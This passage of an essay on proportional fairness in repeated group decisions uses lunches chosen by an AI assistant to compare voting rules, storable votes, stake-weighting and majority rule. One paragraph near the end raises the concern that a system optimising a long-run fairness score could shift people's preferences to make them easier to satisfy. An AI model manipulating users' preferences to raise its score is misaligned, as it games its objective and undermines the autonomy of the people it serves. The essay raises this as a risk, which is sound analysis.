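| Twelve separate questions | 12 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Each question split in two | 24 | 7.2 | 7 |

Bundling decisions can eliminate the minority's entire guaranteed share, and splitting them brings that share closer to 30 percent. But splitting can also hurt a minority whose members agree on the main question and disagree on the details, because they then agree in a smaller fraction of rounds and axioms such as PJR guarantee them less.

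An operator can also dilute a minority's wins by splitting questions. Suppose the office has nine important questions and one minor one, about stationery. A proportional rule gives the minority three of the ten, of which at least two are important. The operator then splits the stationery question into eleven, such as the colour of the pens and the size of the notepads. There are now twenty rounds, and the minority's share is six, all of which could be about stationery. The tally of 14 to 6 would still be proportional, but the majority would have decided every important question.

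An operator can arrange this just by controlling the order of decisions. Frege's method always picks the group furthest behind its quota, so a group of 30 percent wins rounds 2, 6, 9, 12, 16 and 19 if ties go to the larger group. The operator can work this out in advance and schedule decisions about stationery for those rounds.

The order of the questions can change which group decides each one, even when there are only two. Suppose three of five people always vote together, and so do the other two. Under Phragmén's rule, the three win the first round because a win adds a load of 1/3 to each of them, whereas it would add 1/2 to each of the other two. The two then win the second round, because another win would raise the larger group's loads to 2/3. The larger group therefore decides the budget if it comes before the summer party, but the operator can give that decision to the smaller group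 by swapping the two questions.

Adding questions that nobody disputes can also change later results under some rules, as in the earlier PAV example. How an operator breaks ties can matter a great deal too. Suppose Kim, Leo and Mia vote honestly under Phragmén, and lunches alternate between one where everyone likes curry and one where they want noodles, pizza and tacos respectively. With alphabetical tie-breaking, Kim and Leo take turns winning the disputed lunches and Mia never wins one. After each disputed lunch, the winner has the highest load, and the next curry evens out the other two loads. Mia is always one of those two, so she ties for the next disputed lunch and loses the tie-break. This satisfies PJR, because Mia likes the curry served at half of all the lunches. Breaking ties in favour of whoever has gone longest without winning a disputed lunch would solve the problem.

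Drawing the order at random after the list of questions is final would stop the operator from scheduling around the minority's turns, but it would not prevent splitting. Chandak and colleagues mention weighting questions by importance as another possible extension. If the eleven stationery questions together counted as one, the minority's six wins would be worth 6/11 of a question against an entitlement of three, and the shortfall would be obvious. Someone would still have to set the weights, and the groups may disagree about which questions are important.

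## Which guarantee can be defended: every decision, a time window or the total

An operator who splits one stationery question into eleven can make a proportional tally almost meaningless, because the tally counts every win equally. Cumulative proportionality also depends on other assumptions, and someone who rejects them may instead want a share of every decision, or at least of the decisions within each month or year.

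### Two arguments

The argument for counting only the total has four premises:

1. A group's claim is to a share of the outcomes over the whole series.
2. One win is worth as much as another.
3. The people who lose now will still be there when their group wins.
4. The series will continue, and someone will keep a record of it.

If all four are true, group C has no complaint about losing a lunch as long as its total stays near its quota.

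The argument for per-decision proportionality has two premises:

1. Each decision that binds a group gives it a new claim to a share of influence over that decision.
2. A later win does not settle this claim.

The second premise seems too strong for a decision like lunch. Friends who take turns choosing a restaurant don't usually think last week's loser still has a grievance after choosing this week. The premise is more plausible when a decision could cost someone their health or their home. Even then, nobody can fully satisfy the claim if the decision is indivisible. A defender could settle for a share of the voting weight or a chance of deciding, or say that the losers have a claim to compensation. But if later wins count as compensation, this is the same as the first argument.

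### Nine small wins and one large loss

Suppose three of the ten people in the office use wheelchairs. Their taste in food is ordinary, so they like the lunches chosen in the first nine decisions. The tenth decision is whether to move to a building without a lift. The other seven vote to move because it would slightly shorten their commute.

The three have nine wins against a quota of 3, so on paper they have done very well. Counting only disputed decisions doesn't help them either, because there has been just one, which makes their quota 0.3 and their lower quota zero. A cumulative guarantee doesn't protect people who disagree with the majority on only one question, however much that question matters to them.

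In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, meaning how much the choice affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. People with no stake get no vote, which is roughly how countries already handle local matters. They think equal votes are appropriate when stakes are about equal, as they may be in a national election. When stakes are clearly unequal, equal votes are disrespectful to the people with the most to lose, because people with little at stake can outvote them.

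Under their voting rule, each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. If the move would reduce each wheelchair user's welfare by 10 units and raise everyone else's by 2, the office votes 30 to 14 to stay. If people vote in their own interest, the option with the higher total welfare always wins, because the votes for each side add up to what that side stands to gain or lose.

The rule can also favour people who are badly off. Suppose a decision would raise one person's welfare from 64 to 81 and lower another's from 16 to 4. The gain of 17 exceeds the loss of 12. But if we take square roots first, the gain is 1 (from 8 to 9) and the loss is 2 (from 4 to 2), so the second person's vote counts twice as much as the first's.

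Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we still need a vote even if we can measure stakes this well, because a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone, but not which option they prefer. We may know that the choice between two buildings matters most to the wheelchair users without knowing which building they would choose.

Stakes are still difficult to measure, because each person has a separate stake in every choice between two options. Someone may care a great deal about A versus B and not at all about B versus C. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that their principle is a guideline and won't always be easy to apply. Philosophers who favour weighted votes also disagree about the weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, defend a different criterion on grounds of personal autonomy.

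Ordinary majority rule sometimes takes stakes into account by accident. If 60 people care little about a question and 40 care a lot, the 40 will win if more than 20 of the 60 don't vote. Virtual democracy would remove this protection, because it uses a model of each person to count a vote for everyone every time.

### Stakes that depend on earlier wins

Weighting by stakes does not seem to help group C at lunch. If everyone cares equally about their food, the weights are equal and noodles win every week.

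But this changes if a person's stake depends on how often they have already won. Suppose a first win is worth 1, a second 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on. A voter with s wins then has a stake of 1/(s + 1) in the next lunch. Perpetual PAV gives the voter the same weight, so it chooses the same dishes as the stake-weighted majority rule. Proportionality to stakes and proportionality over time are therefore closer than they first appear. An assistant could combine them by multiplying each voter's weight by how much the current decision matters to that voter.

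The result depends heavily on how quickly the value of additional wins declines. If every win is worth the same, A gets all ten lunches. If a person's next win is always worth vastly more than the one after it, each group gets about a third of the lunches regardless of its size. Shares are proportional to size only when the value falls at about the rate PAV uses, so anyone who defends proportionality on welfare grounds has to defend that rate as well.

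### Storable votes

Under *storable votes*, a system developed by the economist Alessandra Casella, each voter gets a fixed stock of votes to spend over a series of yes-or-no decisions. Voters can show how much each decision matters to them by how many votes they spend on it, so nobody has to estimate the stakes.

Suppose seven people disagree with the other three about three decisions, and everyone has three votes. If the seven cast one vote each per decision, the three can save all their votes for the decision they care about most and win it by 9 to 7. But if the seven care about it too and cast two votes each, they win by 14 to 9. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2017) describe the same pattern in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, where a minority can win occasionally, but only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little.

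Smaller groups need a longer series. Two people out of ten have 6 votes over three decisions, which is too few to beat the other eight even if those eight cast only one vote each. Over five decisions they have 10 votes, which is enough to win in that case.

Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, studied a simpler version with a single bonus vote. They used people's responses to estimate how contests would turn out with and without the bonus vote. Even when the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it had only a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, total welfare rose with a probability of 85 to 95 percent.

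Casella and Sanchez (2018) ran an experiment with Californians on four initiatives being prepared for the 2016 ballot. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, they report that storable votes made minority victories possible and led to higher welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting, where each additional vote on the same question costs more than the last, did the same.

Lackner objects that minorities have to store and spend their votes strategically to get a fair share of power. In the example above, the seven could cast 10 of their 21 votes on the decision they expect the three to target. The seven would then have an average of 5.5 votes left for each of the other decisions, so the three would do better to target one of those instead. Each side gains by guessing what the other will do, and a well-organised group will probably guess better than a scattered one.

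Some evidence suggests that this matters less than it seems. According to *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, the best strategies are hard to calculate but share an intuitive feature, that people never cast fewer votes on a decision they care about more. *Storable votes*, a project page at Columbia University, reports that efficiency in experiments was remarkably close to the theoretical prediction. However, efficiency concerns everyone's total welfare, so this doesn't show that a poorly organised minority gets its share.

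Perpetual voting rules save a loser's influence automatically, but they don't let the loser choose where to use it. They also reward some strategic voting, as Mia's free-riding under Phragmén's rule shows.

Storable votes might not protect the wheelchair users. Each person has ten votes, and nobody disputes the nine lunches, so the three could save all 30 of their votes for the decision about the building. Their seven colleagues could do the same and cast 70. The three would win only if the others cared too little to use their votes or needed them for disputes of their own.

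### Wins that come too late

The move is also hard to reverse. Later wins at lunch would do little for people who can't get into the building.

An assistant could count such a decision as more than one round. If the lease runs for five years and the office makes one comparable decision a month, the move might count as 60 rounds. To get back to 30 percent of the total, the three would have to win the next 26 decisions. Their seven colleagues would lose every dispute for more than two years, and the three still wouldn't have a lift. For a permanent decision, no number of later wins would seem right.

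The opposite problem arises when a decision is too easy to reverse. Suppose the minority wins a vote to paint the kitchen blue, and the majority has it repainted a month later. Each side has one win in the tally, but the minority's lasted only a month. Saunders suggests protecting each decision for a period that people set in a separate vote at the same time. Voters would have to weigh the protection they would want if they won against the risk of being stuck with a policy they dislike.

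The third premise, that losers will still be there to benefit later, fails for a system that serves each person once. Suppose 20 percent of a chatbot's users want a certain kind of answer. If the chatbot can't tell who they are, it might give that kind of answer to every fifth user. The group gets its share over time, but four out of five of its members get an answer they didn't want and never come back. Giving a stranger the answer they wanted doesn't compensate them. If claims belong to individuals, the chatbot can offer each of these people at most a fair chance of getting the kind of answer they want. Cumulative proportionality would make sense here only if the group itself had a claim.

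People can also leave before their group's turn. Suppose an assistant plans to serve pizza in weeks 9 and 10, and one of C's two members leaves after week 8. The remaining member gets both pizzas, although the group earned them when it had two members. If each person has a 2 percent chance of leaving in any week, on average about 15 percent of C's members will have left before a first pizza in week 9, compared with 6 percent before a first pizza in week 4.

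### Checking at the end, at intervals or every time

Two sequences with the same totals can therefore differ greatly in fairness. Klassen and colleagues make such differences explicit by evaluating a sequence through three choices: how to measure how well each person has done so far, when to check, and how to combine the results into one score. A *long-term* standard applies only at the end, a *periodic* standard at regular intervals, and an *anytime* standard after every decision.

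Consider two orders for the ten lunches:

- **Mixed:** A, B, A, C, B, A, A, C, B, A
- **Blocks:** A, A, A, A, A, B, B, B, C, C

Both give the groups 5, 3 and 2 wins. The table scores them in two ways. The first is the product of wins from Klassen and colleagues' restaurant example, taken over all groups and all checks. The second is the largest gap between any group's quota and its wins at any check. Products can be compared only within a row, because more checks mean more numbers to multiply.

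| When we check | Product, mixed | Product, blocks | Largest shortfall, mixed | Largest shortfall, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After lunch 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| After lunches 5 and 10 | 120 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After every lunch | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Both orders score the same under the long-term standard. They score differently under the periodic standard, because B and C have won nothing after the first five lunches of the block order. Under the anytime standard, the product is zero for every possible order, since two groups always have no wins after the first lunch. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high score under an anytime standard may be impossible, depending on how the scores are combined. The shortfall is more informative here. In the block order, C is 1.6 wins behind after week 8, and if the lunches stopped then, it would have no wins at all.

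The right standard depends partly on the task. If a robot needs several hours to complete a round of deliveries, some people will always seem neglected halfway through, so it makes more sense to check fairness after each full round.

A periodic check on running totals doesn't protect a group in every period. Suppose C wins two of the first ten lunches and none of the next ten. The product after lunch 20 is not zero, because C's two early wins still count. Restarting the count every ten lunches would show that C won nothing in the second ten, but it would also erase whatever a group was still owed from the previous ten.

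For small, frequent decisions such as lunch, a guarantee within a time window seems easier to defend than one that covers only the total, because wins need to be interchangeable only within the window and people need to stay only that long. The window must still be long enough for a group's quota to reach 1, which takes 1/share rounds, or five lunches for C and a hundred for a group with a 1 percent share. Cumulative guarantees are least reliable for the smallest groups, because at one decision a week, a group with a 1 percent share might wait almost two years, and many of its members could leave in that time.

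Long horizons raise another concern for AI systems in particular. Klassen and colleagues point out that a system's actions can change people's preferences, and that similar preferences may be easier to satisfy. A system that aims for a high score over many years could therefore have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike. No proportional tally would reveal this, because every group would be getting the decisions it wanted.

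### What persistent minorities can complain about

Persistent minorities have the most to gain from any of these guarantees, but philosophers disagree about what their complaint is. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who regularly vote on white supremacy. All the white voters support it and all the black voters oppose it, so it passes every time.

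Black voters' main objection must be to white supremacy itself. They could also object that their preferences always go unsatisfied, but letting them win a third of the votes would remedy that complaint and still leave white supremacy in force two thirds of the time, which is plainly not good enough. In the lunch example, nobody suffers an injustice by eating noodles, so C can complain only about its unsatisfied preferences or its lack of power.

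It is less clear whether C's members lack power as individuals. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), Arash Abizadeh argues that majority rule can conflict with political equality because members of a persistent majority have a "power of numbers" that members of a persistent minority lack. In his view, a member of the majority has this power because most others will probably support whatever that member supports.

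Ingham and Kolodny reply that this confuses correlation with power. Someone who prays for rain whenever it is forecast usually gets it, but has no power over the weather. Similarly, if one white voter had voted against white supremacy, the others would still have voted for it, and that voter would have lost. They also describe five voters, one of whom usually loses four to one. Occasionally two others join her, making her vote decisive. If this happens more than about 13 percent of the time, she has more power on Abizadeh's own measure than a majority member whose vote is never decisive.

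As a group, however, the white voters decide every result and the black voters decide none. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that such differences between groups may matter in themselves, especially where one group has suffered injustice in the past. Lotteries and proportional rules both address this inequality because they let a minority decide some of the time.

*Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* (Mráz, 2023) describes a permanent minority as one that can't form coalitions without giving up the political views that define it. Its members have as much power as anyone else, but that power is worth less to them. Mráz argues that equal status may require giving them more than equal power, while departing from equality as little as possible. Perpetual voting is one way to do this without naming any group in advance, because it gives more voting weight to anyone who keeps losing.

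This also means that the rule treats a cultural minority the same as a few people with eccentric political views. Ingham and Kolodny argue that Abizadeh's view implies that democratic equality requires compensating libertarians or Bolsheviks for being outnumbered, which they think is absurd. A proportional rule compensates them too. That is harmless when people are choosing lunch, because an unusual taste is as good as a common one, but it is harder to justify when a group loses because its arguments are bad.

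### The case for majority rule

*A Place at the Table, or the Whole Damn Dining Room?* (2018), a blog post about American politics, argues that no one has a claim to a fixed share of a democracy's decisions. It says that people who divide up decisions become a loose association of separate groups and stop deliberating as one public, and that anyone who takes democracy seriously has to be prepared to lose.

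Majority rule is especially attractive when alliances keep changing. Suppose nine people vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to take either side, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each person wins about 64 percent of the time. If a randomly drawn voter decides instead, each person's rate falls to about 56 percent.

But a permanent minority is certain to lose, which is more than being prepared to lose, and it gets none of the benefit of changing alliances. The point about deliberation also has less force for an AI assistant. If people never discuss lunch with one another, they have no shared debate to lose when the assistant divides the lunches among them.

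Another argument is that majorities are more likely to be right. If five people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a factual question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. Letting one of them decide would lower this to 60 percent. This is a good reason not to share out factual questions, but it doesn't apply to matters of taste.

AI developers can't always separate judgments of quality from personal preferences. Peters notes that people mix the two when they rate a language model's responses. He also expects that when several models vote to avoid false statements, majority rules will be more accurate than proportional ones.

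Saunders discusses a more formal argument, based on a theorem by Kenneth May. For two options, simple majority rule is the only deterministic rule that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets any single changed vote break a tie. But as Saunders points out, the theorem excludes lotteries from the start. It also covers only rules that use just the votes in the current decision, so it does not show that a rule should ignore who lost earlier decisions.

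### The case for maximising welfare

Sharing the office lunches proportionally produces fewer approvals than ordering noodles every week. Saunders gives a similar example about self-determination. If five people always outvote three over eight decisions, each of the five gets their way eight times, for a total of 40. If the five instead decide five times and the three decide three times, the total falls to 34, but all eight people get their way some of the time.

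A utilitarian may not be persuaded by this, since spreading a good more widely doesn't make up for having less of it. The better reply is that approvals are a poor measure of welfare, because they leave out how much each decision matters and how often a person has already won. If each further win is worth less to a person, at the rate PAV uses, maximising welfare leads to the proportional split.

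Egalitarians may object that proportionality is not equal enough. Each member of A likes five lunches and each member of C only two, because C has fewer members. Giving every group a third of the lunches would make everyone's number of wins nearly the same. Saunders resists this kind of equality because, in his view, democracy requires equal respect for each person's input, which is compatible with unequal satisfaction. If the two pizza lovers won as many lunches as the five noodle lovers, each pizza lover would have two and a half times as much influence as each noodle lover.

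Another option is to aim for enough influence rather than an equal or proportional amount. *Having Enough of a Say* defends a principle of this kind for voting rights, arguing in part that equality alone would be satisfied just as well if nobody had a vote. For repeated decisions, a limit on how long anyone can go without a win comes close to this idea, because it guarantees everyone an occasional win without fixing anyone's share.

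### Rights that no turn can override

Suppose one member of the office has a severe peanut allergy and group B wants satay. Even if B is far behind its quota, its turn does not entitle it to choose food that could put a colleague in hospital.

As with lottery voting, the remedy is to remove unacceptable options before anyone's turn comes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would reach the same result without a separate theory of rights. They see individual rights as covering decisions where only one person has a stake, such as what to think or where to live, so that person should have all the power over them. Group freedoms work the same way when a joint activity affects nobody outside the group.

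Lackner also limits the case for perpetual voting. He notes that including minorities is not necessarily beneficial in high-stakes political decisions, particularly when some people hold extremist views harmful to society.

Deciding what belongs on the list is the difficult part. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, distinguishes protections for individual rights from rules that protect the interests of legislative minorities, such as the filibuster in the US Senate. It argues that some minority protections are essential to liberal democracy and others are contrary to it. If the assistant treated every strong preference as a right, the groups could veto each other's dishes until there was nothing left to serve.
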